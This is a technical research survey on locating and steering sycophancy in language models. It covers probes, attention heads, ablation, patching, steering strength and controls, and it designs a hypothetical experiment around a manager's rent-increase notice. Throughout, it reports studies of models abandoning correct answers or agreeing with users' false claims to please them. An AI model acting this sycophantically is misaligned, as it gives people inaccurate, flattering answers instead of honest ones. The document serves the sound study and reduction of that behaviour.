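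If an experimenter disabled only the opinion heads, the manager's unease might still influence the model. The objection would then survive and look independent, even though the unease had produced it. Disabling the pushback heads as well could suppress an independent objection, because those heads carry the model's own earlier answer and may be part of its assessment. Experimenters therefore need to search separately for the heads that respond to a stated wish and those that respond to vague unease, in each model. Gemma, for example, abandoned its correct answer in response to bare doubt on only 0.8% of the questions it could answer, which left too few examples to search for pushback heads.

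In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues also studied users who express doubt without naming an answer. They trained probes to detect whether a model's reply kept or abandoned a correct answer, then steered the model along the probes' directions. The best probe on Gemma-3-4B's residual stream was 99.6% accurate. The table gives the percentage of correct first answers that the models abandoned when challenged.

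| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |
| Probe direction, MLP | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |

The residual-stream probe was almost perfectly accurate, but steering along its direction barely affected Gemma, and in Llama the equivalent direction did no better than a random direction in the heads. Steering the heads along the probe directions worked in both models. On two other sets of exam questions, the same head intervention had a smaller effect, lowering the rate by 1 to 8 points.

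A probe can be accurate for reasons mostly unrelated to the cause of the behavior. In one example from the study, the sycophantic reply opens with an apology and the non-sycophantic reply does not. If the probes processed such text, they could have scored well from the wording alone.

The heads that Genadi and colleagues steered may also reflect the model's tendency to give in more than its record of the user's opinion. While the model wrote its second answer, these heads attended mostly to the user's disagreement and to the model's own conciliatory phrases, such as "My apologies", so they may partly be continuing a concession the model had already begun. For the tenant notice, the signal has to come from heads that act before the reply starts.

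### Opinions, expertise and the late layers

Even a signal that appears before the reply might represent more than a wish, because a user's opinion can also be evidence about the facts. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) help somewhat to tell the two apart. They put a wrong opinion in front of MMLU questions for seven models with roughly 7 billion parameters. On average, the models agreed with the user on 63.7% of the questions, including some they would have got wrong anyway.

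Wang and colleagues then had the user claim a level of expertise, from beginner to professor. The claimed level changed the rate of agreement by no more than 4.4% in any model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average activations for the three levels were nearly the same, with cosine similarities between 0.90 and 0.997.

A model that treated the user's opinion as evidence should give more weight to a professor's than to a beginner's. These models barely did, so their agreement looks more like deference than learning from the user. But they are small, and some date from 2022 and 2023, so newer models may give expertise more weight.

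Grammatical person mattered more than expertise. Models agreed with "I believe" more often than with "they believe", by 13.6% on average, even when the believer had the same credentials. This suggests a control for the tenant notice, which is to change the original sentence to "It hasn't sat well with my colleague all week". The new sentence is about as strong a hint of a problem with the notice, but much weaker evidence of what the manager wants to hear. If a supposed wish signal responds equally to both sentences, it is probably tracking unease or evidence of a problem.

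Wang and colleagues place the decisive change later in the model than Chen and colleagues do. Using the logit lens on Llama-3.1-8B, they found that the model's preference shifts toward the user's answer at about layer 19, which they describe as the opinion overriding what the model has learned. The two accounts are compatible because the lens detects a signal only once it resembles an answer, so the opinion can enter at layer 12 and become visible several layers later.

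Wang and colleagues also swapped activations between runs with and without the opinion. Inserting activations from the run without the opinion into the run with it reduced sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse swap induced sycophancy. But they made the swap at Llama's last layer, layer 32, where the activation mostly reflects the finished answer. The same swap on the tenant notice would replace the objection itself, so it would not reveal what caused the objection.

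### Earlier work on other people's beliefs

Researchers were looking for representations of other people's beliefs inside models before they traced sycophancy to particular attention heads. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B short stories in which a character may or may not know what has happened. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk while she isn't looking, so she wrongly believes the pitcher still contains oat milk.

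Many attention heads encoded what was true in the story, but only a small group in the middle layers encoded the character's belief with more than 80% accuracy. Steering toward the character's belief alone had little effect. Using a direction for false statements that the character believes raised accuracy from 33% to 66% on stories like Noor's, but accuracy fell from 95% to 85% on stories in which the character had seen the change.

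For the tenant notice, if every manager who wants to be stopped is doing something harmful, the direction may represent the harm rather than the wish to be stopped. The examples therefore need to include cases where the user's wish differs from the right response, such as harmless requests from people who hope to be talked out of them.

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) looked at the user instead of a character, and presented evidence that a prominent open model has internal information about the person it is talking to, such as their age (a "user model"). It then connected this user model to a prototype interface meant to make chatbots more transparent. Unlike age, the manager's wish may change from one sentence to the next.

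### Building a direction for the manager's wish

No published study appears to have isolated a signal for a user's wish to hear an objection. Chen and colleagues used factual questions and left open whether the same heads carry preferences in open-ended conversations. But models do make assumptions about users' unstated wishes. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026), models reported assuming that a user wanted, for example, validation, emotional support or an objective view. The more a model assumed that the user wanted emotional support, the more validating its reply tended to be.

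*Social Priors* (2026) reports that probes trained on the internal representation of these assumptions can also steer sycophancy. This may be the closest anyone has come to a causal signal for an unstated wish. But when *Social Priors* repeated the original questions on 300 requests for advice, the correlation between assumption and validation was 0.31 instead of 0.62. In a version of the model shaped by antisocial descriptions of users, the link disappeared, and the belief that the user was right predicted validation instead. A signal found in one model may therefore not work in another.

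Most of these wishes are for comfort or approval, whereas a wish to be stopped calls for disagreement. The closest to it is the wish for an objective view, but assuming that wish unexpectedly made models more sycophantic. So a direction for wanting to be stopped needs its own examples.

The reluctant and hurried managers in the earlier pairs differ in both mood and what they want, so a better set varies the two separately. The invented messages below differ only in these sentences, none of which adds a fact about the tenants or the building.

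| | Wants to be stopped | Wants it done |
|---|---|---|
| Uneasy | "I suppose that part has to go. It hasn't sat well with me all week." | "That part has to go. I've felt bad about it all week, but I've decided, so please just write it." |
| Cheerful | "That part has to go! Unless you can talk me out of it, which I'd love." | "That part has to go! Thanks, you're saving my afternoon." |

Subtracting the average activation for the right column from the average for the left gives a wish direction in which mood largely cancels out. Subtracting the bottom row's average from the top row's gives a mood direction for comparison. If removing the mood direction has the same effect on the objection as removing the wish direction, the wish direction probably still contains mood.

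The experimenter then has to check that the model reads the messages as intended. The uneasy manager in the left column never asks to be stopped, and a model might infer that they only want sympathy. Holmov and colleagues avoided this problem by labeling conversations with the model's own beliefs. They asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether the user was seeking the truth or confirmation, and rotated the answers so that no letter had an advantage. An experimenter could likewise ask the model what the manager hopes to hear, in a separate copy of the conversation so that the question doesn't influence the reply.

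The experimenter should also check whether the wish affects the reply at all. Hassani and colleagues ran a version of each item with the answer left open, to see how far a stated belief moved the model's preference. With the tenant notice, the experimenter would count objections to each of the four messages. If objections are equally common in both columns, the wish has no visible effect on them, and the scenario cannot show whether the intervention works.

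The results on opinion heads suggest recording the output of each early head at the last token of the prompt, as well as the residual stream. For each scenario, the experimenter can copy one head's output from the "wants it done" message into the "wants to be stopped" message and see whether objections decrease. Heads that have this effect across many scenarios are candidates for the wish signal. The experimenter should exclude heads that affect objections just as much when the facts change and the wish stays the same, because the test has to preserve the facts.

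Another option is to learn the signal and how to rewrite it at the same time, as Holmov and colleagues did. Their method compresses the last-token activation into 128 numbers and adds these to a second copy of the same model, which has not seen the conversation. Training adjusts the compression until the second copy answers questions about the user as the first copy would. Edits to these numbers changed what Llama-3.1-8B inferred about a user in 78% of cases, compared with 21% for ordinary steering of the full activation. But they also changed 37% of the model's answers about other attributes. Editing the manager's wish could therefore also change how honest or upset the manager seems, and either change might affect the objection.

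The held-out test scenarios should come from other areas of life, such as a resignation letter or a message to an ex-partner. The direction should separate people who want to be stopped from people who don't, whatever their mood. Reversing it should change the model's answer to "What does this person hope to hear?" but not its answer to "How long do the tenants have to contest the increase?"

The experimenter should separately score the scenarios that convey the wish only through tone. If a direction misses these, an objection caused by the manager's unease could survive the test.

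## Adding, removing and swapping signals, and how strongly

An experimenter who has found a direction for the manager's wish can subtract it, remove it, copy in an activation from another run, or set the wish signal to an average. An objection can survive one of these interventions but not another.

### Four interventions

Let h be the activation at some layer and token. Let v be the wish direction, which points from managers who want the notice done toward managers who want to be stopped. Dividing v by its length gives the unit vector v̂. The dot product v̂·h is the wish component of h, the amount of h that lies along v. Let c̄ be the average wish component over a balanced set of messages, and let h′ be the activation at the same place in a run with another manager's message.

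| Intervention | New activation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | h − αv | Does the model still object after a push of fixed size toward "wants it done"? |
| Directional ablation | h − (v̂·h)v̂ | Does the objection depend on what the activation holds along this direction? |
| Mean ablation | h − (v̂·h)v̂ + c̄v̂ | Would the model still object if the manager's wish looked average? |
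| Patching | h′ | Would the model still object if this activation came from the other manager's message? |

The multiplier α is the steering strength. Adding a vector is the same operation as subtraction with the sign reversed.

Patching comes closest to do(W = w) in the original definition, because it gives the signal a value that the model produced for an actual message. But patching a whole activation also carries over the other manager's mood and any other differences between the two messages. An experimenter can instead swap only the wish component, by replacing h with h − (v̂·h)v̂ + (v̂·h′)v̂.

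### One activation in numbers

Suppose activations have three numbers and v is (3, 4, 0). Its length is 5, so v̂ is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The reluctant manager's message gives the activation (4, 7, 2), with a wish component of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 8. The hurried manager's message gives (1, 3, 2), with a wish component of 3. The average of the two wish components is 5.5.

| Intervention | Reluctant manager's activation | Wish component, reluctant | Wish component, hurried |
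|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 7, 2) | 8 | 3 |
| Subtraction, α = 1 | (1, 3, 2) | 3 | −2 |
| Subtraction, α = 2 | (−2, −1, 2) | −2 | −7 |
| Directional ablation | (−0.8, 0.6, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | (2.5, 5, 2) | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Subtraction with α = 1 makes the reluctant manager look exactly like the hurried one. With α = 2, it overshoots to −2, further toward "wants it done" than the hurried manager's own message. If the objection disappears at that strength, the cause may be eagerness that the experimenter created.

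Subtraction also leaves the two managers 5 units apart at every strength, so the model can still respond differently to them. Both kinds of ablation remove that difference because they give every message the same wish component.

Directional ablation removes the difference between the two messages by setting both to zero along the direction, which in this example is past the hurried manager's 3. Zero is neutral only if neutral messages average zero along the direction, and there is no general reason they should. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts common interventions on one scale to show this. A dose of +1 leaves a signal unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between the values for two matched prompts, and −1 gives it the opposite prompt's value. On that scale, directional ablation of the reluctant manager's message is a dose of −2.2, well past a full reversal.

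Ahmad and colleagues studied four models that judged factual statements true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. Setting those neurons to zero changed the signal with a different strength for each pair of statements. Setting them to their average was neutral across the dataset as a whole, but not for every pair. The error was largest for pairs whose two statements differed little to begin with, because even a small error is large relative to that difference.

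For the tenant notice, mean ablation is therefore a better default than directional ablation, as long as the average includes equal numbers of reluctant and hurried managers. An average taken mostly from reluctant managers would make every message look somewhat reluctant.

### When later layers restore the effect

Removing a signal at one layer may change the reply less than expected because later layers make up part of the difference, an effect researchers call self-repair. The 2024 paper *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* gives the example of an attention head that contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct answer. If an experimenter ablates the head and the logit margin falls by only 0.2, later components have made up about 0.3.

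Ahmad and colleagues argue that this can happen without a backup mechanism switching on. Some later neurons already counteract the signal in the untouched model, and they counteract it less when the signal is weaker. Of 81 later directions that the main neurons could influence, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion to the dose, and 52 of those worked against the signal. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) similarly reports that later layers counteract earlier ones on nearly all tokens in ordinary runs. Ahmad and colleagues tested only one-word verdicts, so their account may not apply to a written objection.

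If it does, this kind of compensation is not a problem for the test. The test is meant to show whether the model would object if it inferred a different wish. The opposing neurons would also adjust in a natural run with a different wish, so the result should include their adjustment.

It is a problem if the wish itself comes back after an experimenter removes it, since the objection could then survive because of the manager's unease. The opinion heads that Chen and colleagues found sit in several early layers, so if the experimenter removes the wish at the last token in layer 12, heads in later layers can copy it to that token again from the manager's message.

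To remedy this, the experimenter can repeat the intervention at every later layer, much as Jalal-Kamali did, or intervene at the tokens of the manager's message before any head copies from them. Either way, the experimenter should train a new probe on the later layers to see whether the wish is readable there again. The old probe could miss it if it returns along a different direction.

### Why firm objections survive more easily

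Steering strength has a fairly regular effect on behavior, within limits. The effect is easiest to see in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that something happens to the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 95% has about 2.94, and 5% has about −2.94.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that steering shifts the log-odds of a behavior by an amount proportional to the strength:

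log-odds after steering = log-odds before steering + a × m

Here m is the strength, and a is a constant for the model, layer and vector. The reasoning is that if a model represents a concept along a direction, a simple classifier can read the concept from a weighted sum of the activation. Moving the activation along that direction adds the same amount to the sum whatever else the activation contains. A constant shift in log-odds becomes an S-shaped curve in probability, steep in the middle and flat near 0% and 100%.

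To test this, Bigelow and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements typical of a persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They varied the strength of a CAA vector for the persona and put between 0 and 128 example answers in the prompt. The effects of the vector and the examples added up in log-odds. A formula with four fitted constants predicted the model's answers at vector strengths left out of the fit, and the correlation between predicted and actual answers was 0.98. The correlation was the same for the 70-billion-parameter version.

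The regularity held for strengths between −3 and 3 on some personas but only between −1.5 and 1.5 on others. At much larger strengths, the answers drifted toward 50%, or chance on a yes-or-no question, even when the prompt contained many examples. Steering usually worked at only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on some models, including Phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues picked personas that models adopt quickly from examples, so these may be favorable cases.

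Suppose an intervention shifts the log-odds of objecting by −2. The same shift has very different effects on objections that start at different rates:

| Objection rate before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Objection rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.60 | 93% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.94 | 72% |
| 80% | 1.39 | −0.61 | 35% |
| 60% | 0.41 | −1.59 | 17% |

A model might object to the tenant notice in 95% of runs and to an inflated job reference in 60%. If survival means that the model still objects in most runs after the intervention, the first objection could survive and the second fail even though the intervention had the same effect on both. Survival therefore partly measures how firmly the model objected at the start, and a tester who compared only the outcomes would wrongly conclude that the second objection depended more on the user's wishes.

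Matching the starting rates does not fully solve this if the intervention is subtraction, because a drop under subtraction is weak evidence that the user's wish contributed to the objection. For example, two objections might both start at log-odds of 3, or about 95%. In the first, the facts contribute all 3. In the second, the facts contribute 1 and the wish contributes 2. Subtracting enough of the wish direction to shift the log-odds by −2 takes both to 73%. Mean ablation also takes the second to 73%, but it leaves the first at 95% because its wish component is already average. This example assumes that the two influences simply add and that the direction carries only the wish.

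Testers should report the change in log-odds as well as the rates, though estimating it for very firm objections takes many runs. If the model objects in 95 of 100 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%, or 2.1 to 3.8 in log-odds. That range is almost as wide as the shift of −2 in the example. If testers keep only the cases in which the model nearly always objects to a plain request, they select the cases where the objection most easily survives and the shift is hardest to measure. A set of test requests should therefore include some with starting rates between 60% and 90%.

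### Uneven and reversed effects

The log-odds formula describes averages, and results for single requests can be quite different. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built CAA vectors for 36 behaviors in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Adding the vector made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the test questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviors.

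Vectors worked better when the activation differences from the individual training pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped little along the vector. A follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), also attributes most of the unreliability to differences that point in different directions and so largely cancel out when averaged. The lengths of the differences varied about as much for behaviors that were easy to steer as for those that were not.

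An average shift of −2 could thus include requests on which the intervention made the model object more. If the tenant notice is one of them, the fact that the objection survived is little evidence of whether it is independent. An experimenter can check for this problem before steering by measuring how closely each scenario's wish difference aligns with the average. After steering, separate results for each request are more useful than one average.

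A stronger intervention does not always have a larger effect, either. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* tested CAA at several strengths on three models. The table gives its results for Gemma-2-9B on claims about language-processing tasks, where the user has stated a view. The last column covers answers that were neither the honest option nor the user's.

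| Strength | Honest (%) | Sycophantic (%) | Other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −180 | 29.0 | 51.0 | 20.0 |
| −80 | 47.6 | 52.4 | 0.0 |
| 0 | 39.0 | 61.0 | 0.0 |
| 80 | 38.3 | 51.7 | 10.0 |
| 120 | 13.4 | 86.6 | 0.0 |
| 180 | 23.2 | 64.6 | 12.2 |

Sycophancy fell at a strength of 80, rose sharply at 120 and fell again at 180. An experimenter who tested only one positive strength could have concluded that the vector reduced sycophancy, greatly increased it or hardly affected it. On math problems, strengths of 180 and −180 both lowered Gemma's sycophancy from 57.1% to 18.6%, and more than a third of the answers fell into neither category. Because adding and subtracting the vector had the same effect, general disruption is a more likely cause than the signal.

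The same study proposes a method with a smoother response. It takes the differences between sycophantic and honest examples and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the 100 to 150 directions along which those differences vary most. It then splits each activation, measured from the average difference μ, into a part p inside that set of directions and a remainder r, and rescales them by different amounts:

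new activation = μ + β²p + βr

Setting β to 1 changes nothing. Values above 1 made the models more honest, and values below 1 made them more sycophantic. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between strength and honesty was 0.92, where 1 means that every increase in strength raised honesty. For CAA it was −0.12. The method also responded mostly steadily on free-form answers, though the test used only 30 examples per setting.

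A smooth response is useful for control, but it doesn't show that the method isolates sycophancy. The formula rescales the whole activation, so setting β to 0 would erase everything the model had computed at that point, including information about the tenants. When the experimenters dropped the remainder and kept only the PCA part, high strengths produced mostly answers in neither category. The method is therefore a poor way to remove a wish, but its results are a good reason to test more than one or two strengths.

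### Where the useful range ends

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains why large strengths fail. Before a language model turns its final activation into a prediction, it rescales the activation to a standard size. If an experimenter has added an enormous vector, almost nothing of the original activation is left after rescaling. In the limit, the output depends only on the vector and not on the prompt, so the model can't object to the tenant notice request.

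Damage begins well before that. In their simplified mathematical model, steering in either direction worsens the prediction of ordinary text. For small strengths, the harm grows with the square of α, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples it. Experiments on eleven language models showed the same pattern, with harm lowest near zero and rising in both directions. As strength increased, the probability of most words related to the concept rose and then fell, while the share of replies that expressed the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve.

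Extreme strengths can still help an experimenter see what a vector contains. Taimeskhanov and colleagues pushed a sycophancy vector to a strength of 200 and looked at the most likely next words, which included "superior", "brilliant" and "admiring". Their vector seems to have captured flattery more than agreement. If pushing a wish direction that far produced words such as "sorry" and "guilty", the experimenter would have reason to suspect that it encodes the manager's mood.

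They suggest finding the largest strength at which the output is still sound, then choosing the strength below it that produces the most of the target concept without losing more than a fixed amount of quality. An objection test needs a different second step, because an experimenter who tunes the strength until objections disappear will always find a collapse.

The experimenter would do better to set the strength by its effect on the model's answer to "What does this person hope to hear?". Before counting objections, they could use separate scenarios to find the smallest strength that makes the answer for reluctant managers match the usual answer for hurried ones.

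### Comparing directions at the same side effect

The effect of a given α depends on the length of the vector and the size of the model's activations. So if a wish direction reduces objections more than a mood direction does at α = 1, it may do so only because it disturbs the model more.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared steering directions at strengths that had equal side effects. They ran 200 neutral sentences through a model with and without steering and measured how much its next-word predictions changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the predictions are identical. They then adjusted the strength of each direction until they all changed the predictions by the same amount.

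When side effects were equal, the direction that best detected a concept was not the best one for changing it. For truthfulness, the best probe direction shifted the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as the plain difference of averages that CAA uses. This agrees with the earlier Gemma result, where an almost perfectly accurate residual-stream probe gave a nearly useless steering direction.

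Sadeghi and Becker also steered three models toward answering "I don't know" to trivia questions the models had got wrong. They called an error uncertain if the model repeated the wrong answer in at most two of five further attempts, and confident if it did so in at least four. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of questions the model declined to answer.

| Errors and direction | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
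|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors, "unknown" direction | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | +7 | +9 | +1 |
| Confident errors, "unknown" direction | +5 | +4 | +2 |

The "unknown" direction did much more than a random one with the same side effect, so its content mattered. But at higher strengths, the random direction also changed many more uncertain answers than confident ones. Sadeghi and Becker conclude that uncertain answers change under any push, as one would also expect from the log-odds table. A hesitant objection could likewise disappear under an intervention unrelated to the manager's wish.

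Sadeghi and Becker point out that interventions with equal side effects on neutral sentences may still disrupt the task unequally. Changing a direction could have no effect on encyclopedia text and still interfere with how a model handles tenancy law. An experimenter testing the tenant notice should therefore include some ordinary housing questions among the neutral texts, and also test for damage to particular abilities.

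### What to report

A result at a single strength is hard to interpret, so a report should include a full sweep of strengths, from zero in both directions until the replies clearly degrade, with small steps near zero. If the model's objections depend on the user's wish, moving the signal toward "wants to be stopped" should have the opposite effect on them from moving it toward "wants it done". The same sweep can track how the model treats users who are right and users who are wrong.

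Researchers also need to measure output quality at each strength. For the tenant notice, they can sort the replies into objections, competent notices without an objection, and everything else, such as garbled text or a notice for the wrong building. If objections fall from 95% to 40% while competent notices rise from 5% to 58%, the model has changed what it does with the request. If garbled text has replaced most of the missing objections, the intervention has broken the model, and the drop isn't evidence about the effect of the manager's wish. The model's loss on ordinary text is a useful second measure because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of the replies.

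The last item is a comparison with random vectors of the same length, added at the same layers and tokens. One or two are not enough, because their effects vary widely. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding back a particular direction after an ablation restored 8.0 percentage points of lost performance, while 22 random directions of the same length restored 6.8 points on average, with a standard deviation just as large. The experiment therefore could not show that the chosen direction was special. With 20 random vectors, a wish direction that was no different from a random one would have a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of reducing objections more than all of them.

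Ablation needs a different control, because removing a random direction barely changes an activation. In 8,192 dimensions, an activation's component along a random direction is typically about 1% of the activation's length, while its component along a wish direction may be many times larger. Jalal-Kamali's random-direction control may therefore have disturbed the model much less than the real intervention. A fairer control moves the activation in a random direction by the same distance as the ablation. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) uses this kind of control on a vision model, keeping the size and position of each change and removing only its relation to what the model had computed.

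## Whether the direction carries sycophancy or agreement in general

Subtracting a vector built from ordinary CAA pairs for the tenant notice would push the model to object whatever its reasons. Some vectors that researchers call sycophancy directions may have the same flaw and work by making a model disagree with everyone. They could even make the model object to requests it would otherwise have carried out without comment. The experimenter therefore has to check how a direction affects agreement that the model ought to keep.

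### Asking about both sides of a topic

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Matthew Buchan measured this in Llama-3-8B by having users take both sides of 25 topics in separate conversations. Six topics were matters of taste, such as cats against dogs, and seven were matters of opinion, such as remote work, on which training might have given the model a preference. Another six were common misconceptions, and the last six were settled facts, such as whether the Earth is flat or round. Buchan prompted the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation and to say yes or no to the user's view before explaining. He ran each version 20 times.

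Testing a model with users on each side of a topic shows whether it has a view or just agrees with the user. Llama agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies but only 16% of the time with the reverse, which suggests a preference for books rather than sycophancy. On pets, it agreed with the cat lover every time and with the dog lover 95% of the time. Buchan called a topic sycophantic if the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time. Seven topics qualified, five of them matters of taste, and the model agreed with users on these topics 93% of the time on average.

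Buchan then computed a direction at layer 8 by subtracting the average activation before agreeing replies from the average before disagreeing ones. Adding this direction at a strength of 2 cut agreement by 89% on the sycophantic topics, from a starting rate of 93%, and by 14% on true statements such as "The Earth is round", from 96%. The figures for true statements appear to leave out the statement that humans and dinosaurs did not live at the same time, which the model initially accepted only 55% of the time. Across all six facts, agreement fell by 20%.

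Removing the direction lowered agreement with true statements, but by less than it lowered agreement with false ones. If the direction carried only sycophancy, agreement with true statements would not have changed, and if removing it simply pushed the model toward "no", agreement would have fallen about equally for both groups. Different starting rates don't explain the gap, since the drop for false statements is still about three times as large on the log-odds scale.

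A weaker intervention would still have reduced agreement with the true statements. At a strength of 1, agreement with them fell to 78%, while agreement on the sycophantic topics was still 33%. At 2, the figures were 72% and 9%. Replies stayed readable up to a strength of 2, but at 4 fewer than 68% gave a usable answer. On a subset of the items, a random direction produced a gap of only 7% between the two groups, compared with 75% for the real one. The gap therefore depends on the content of the direction, although this control doesn't show how much of the lost agreement with true statements came simply from disturbing the model.

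The loss also depended on the prompt. Buchan took three true statements that the model always accepted and applied the vector at a strength of 1 under three prompts.

| Prompt | Agreement with true statements after steering (%) | Agreement on three taste topics before steering (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Casual friend | 97 | 93 |
| No persona | 70 | 5 |
| Honest expert | 93 | 2 |

Without the persona there was almost no sycophancy to remove, but the vector still reduced the model's correct agreement by 30 points. Buchan suggests that the casual setting partly protects factual agreement. Each figure for the true statements rests on only 30 replies, but the warning is relevant to the tenant notice because the vector came from casual conversations and the manager is requesting a document. An experimenter who checks for side effects only on the kind of prompt that produced the vector could miss most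 of the damage.

It is unclear how far these results extend to other models. Mistral-7B was sycophantic on mostly the same topics, but the same method lowered its agreement on them only from 96% to 85%, which was too small a drop for a meaningful test of what else the vector changed.

### The question about zoos

Buchan could predict fairly well which topics would respond to steering. The predictor was the lower of a topic's two agreement rates, which is high only if the model agrees with both sides. It correlated with the size of the drop at 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones.

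The main exception was an ethical question. Llama agreed 73% of the time with a user who said zoos are unethical and should be closed, and 87% of the time with one who said they are ethical and serve an important purpose. These answers look as sycophantic as the ones about pets. Agreement fell by only 24%, compared with a predicted 72%.

Buchan suggests that the model may have a trained value here, which resembles sycophancy in its answers but works differently inside. If so, the case is encouraging for an objection test, because a principled commitment survived a push that removed mere compliance. But a model with a firm view on closing zoos should have resisted one of the two users. Its value might be looser, such as concern for animals, which would let it accept something in both statements.

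The model may also have been sycophantic about zoos in a way that this direction doesn't capture. The direction came mostly from tastes, everyday opinions and facts, so it may miss deference on moral questions. Similarly, an objection to the tenant notice could survive because it reflects the model's values or because the experimenter removed the wrong thing. One topic with 15 replies per side isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, and one poor prediction among 12 may also be due to chance.

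### Separate directions for true and false agreement

Vennemeyer and colleagues report a much cleaner separation. They computed one direction for agreement with false claims, another for agreement with true claims and a third for exaggerated praise, using nine datasets of arithmetic and simple facts. In Qwen3-30B, the two agreement directions were almost identical in layers 2 to 10 (cosine similarity of about 0.99). By layer 25 they were nearly perpendicular, with a similarity of about 0.07, and from layer 30 the similarity partly recovered. The praise direction stayed separate from both throughout. Four other models showed the same general pattern.

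Adding the direction for false agreement changed false agreement far more than it changed the other two behaviors. The table gives averages over all layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Change in agreement with false claims | Larger of the changes in true agreement and praise |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 | 0.6 |

When Taimeskhanov and colleagues pushed the sycophancy vector to its limit, the model produced words like "brilliant" and "admiring". If praise and deference are separate, subtracting such a vector in the tenant conversation might remove compliments to the manager's conscience but leave the sycophantic objection in place.

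### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of layer may explain part of the disagreement. Buchan steered at layer 8, in the range where Vennemeyer and colleagues found that true and false agreement share a direction. A plausible reason for the overlap is that the model can't yet tell whether the user is right, which determines whether agreement is sycophantic. Chen and colleagues found that the closely related Llama-3.1-8B retrieves its own answer only from about layer 17, so before that the model may register the user's claim without having anything to compare it with. Buchan saw the same unwanted loss at layer 16. Steering at layer 24, where the directions might have separated, barely changed the replies.

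The two directions also come from different comparisons. Buchan compared all agreeing replies with all disagreeing ones, so that direction contains agreement by construction. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared agreement with false claims against everything else, including agreement with true claims, and read the activation at the end of the finished reply. By then the model has processed a false statement in its own answer, so their direction may partly represent falsehood instead of deference. They leave open how it relates to honesty.

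Buchan found a sign that Llama distinguishes the two kinds of agreement as early as layer 8. The activations for sycophantic and factual agreement varied along mostly different directions, but the steering vector overlapped equally with both sets of directions. If so, the model represents the distinction, but a simple difference of averages can't use it. However, the sycophantic replies were mostly about tastes, while the factual ones were about science and history, so the activations may differ because of their subjects. The control split the replies at random, which mixed the subjects, so it could not rule this out.

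The two studies also count different things as sycophancy. Buchan's study examined easygoing agreement on matters of taste, while Vennemeyer and colleagues examined endorsement of claims the model knew to be false. Vennemeyer and colleagues kept only questions the model could answer. Without a user's claim in the prompt, the correct answer had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as the next best and had to appear in at least 80% of 50 attempts. Cats against dogs could not pass this filter because it has no correct answer. The settled facts might have passed, but Buchan's model accepted the false side of those less than 6% of the time.

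The most important difference for an objection test is that Vennemeyer and colleagues raised sycophancy, while the other study lowered it. After the knowledge filter, their models almost never agreed with false claims, so they started from near-zero sycophancy. Their result shows that a direction can produce sycophantic agreement without affecting genuine agreement, but the tester needs to remove sycophancy from a model that already shows it. They also suppressed genuine agreement using the direction for genuine agreement, and sycophantic agreement hardly changed, but it was already so low that it could hardly have fallen.

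Their one suppression result for sycophantic agreement comes from harder questions based on TruthfulQA, where a user offers a guess and the knowledge filter does not apply. Qwen3-30B initially agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its replies and with true claims in 6.2%. Subtracting the false-agreement direction at a strength of 32 lowered these figures to 45.3% and 6.0%. Genuine agreement had only 6.2 percentage points to lose, so the larger point drop in sycophantic agreement is weak evidence that the effect is selective. Relative to their starting values, sycophantic agreement fell by 9% and genuine agreement by 3%, compared with 89% and 14% in Buchan's experiment. The 3% drop is about five replies out of 2,451, so the comparison is very rough, but it gives no reason to think that the later, more refined direction removes sycophancy more cleanly.

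Vennemeyer and colleagues also used SYCON-Bench, in which a user presses a false assumption over several turns. They again increased sycophancy, and the model gave in earlier, by 0.26 turns with the false-agreement direction and by 0.02 turns with the genuine-agreement direction.

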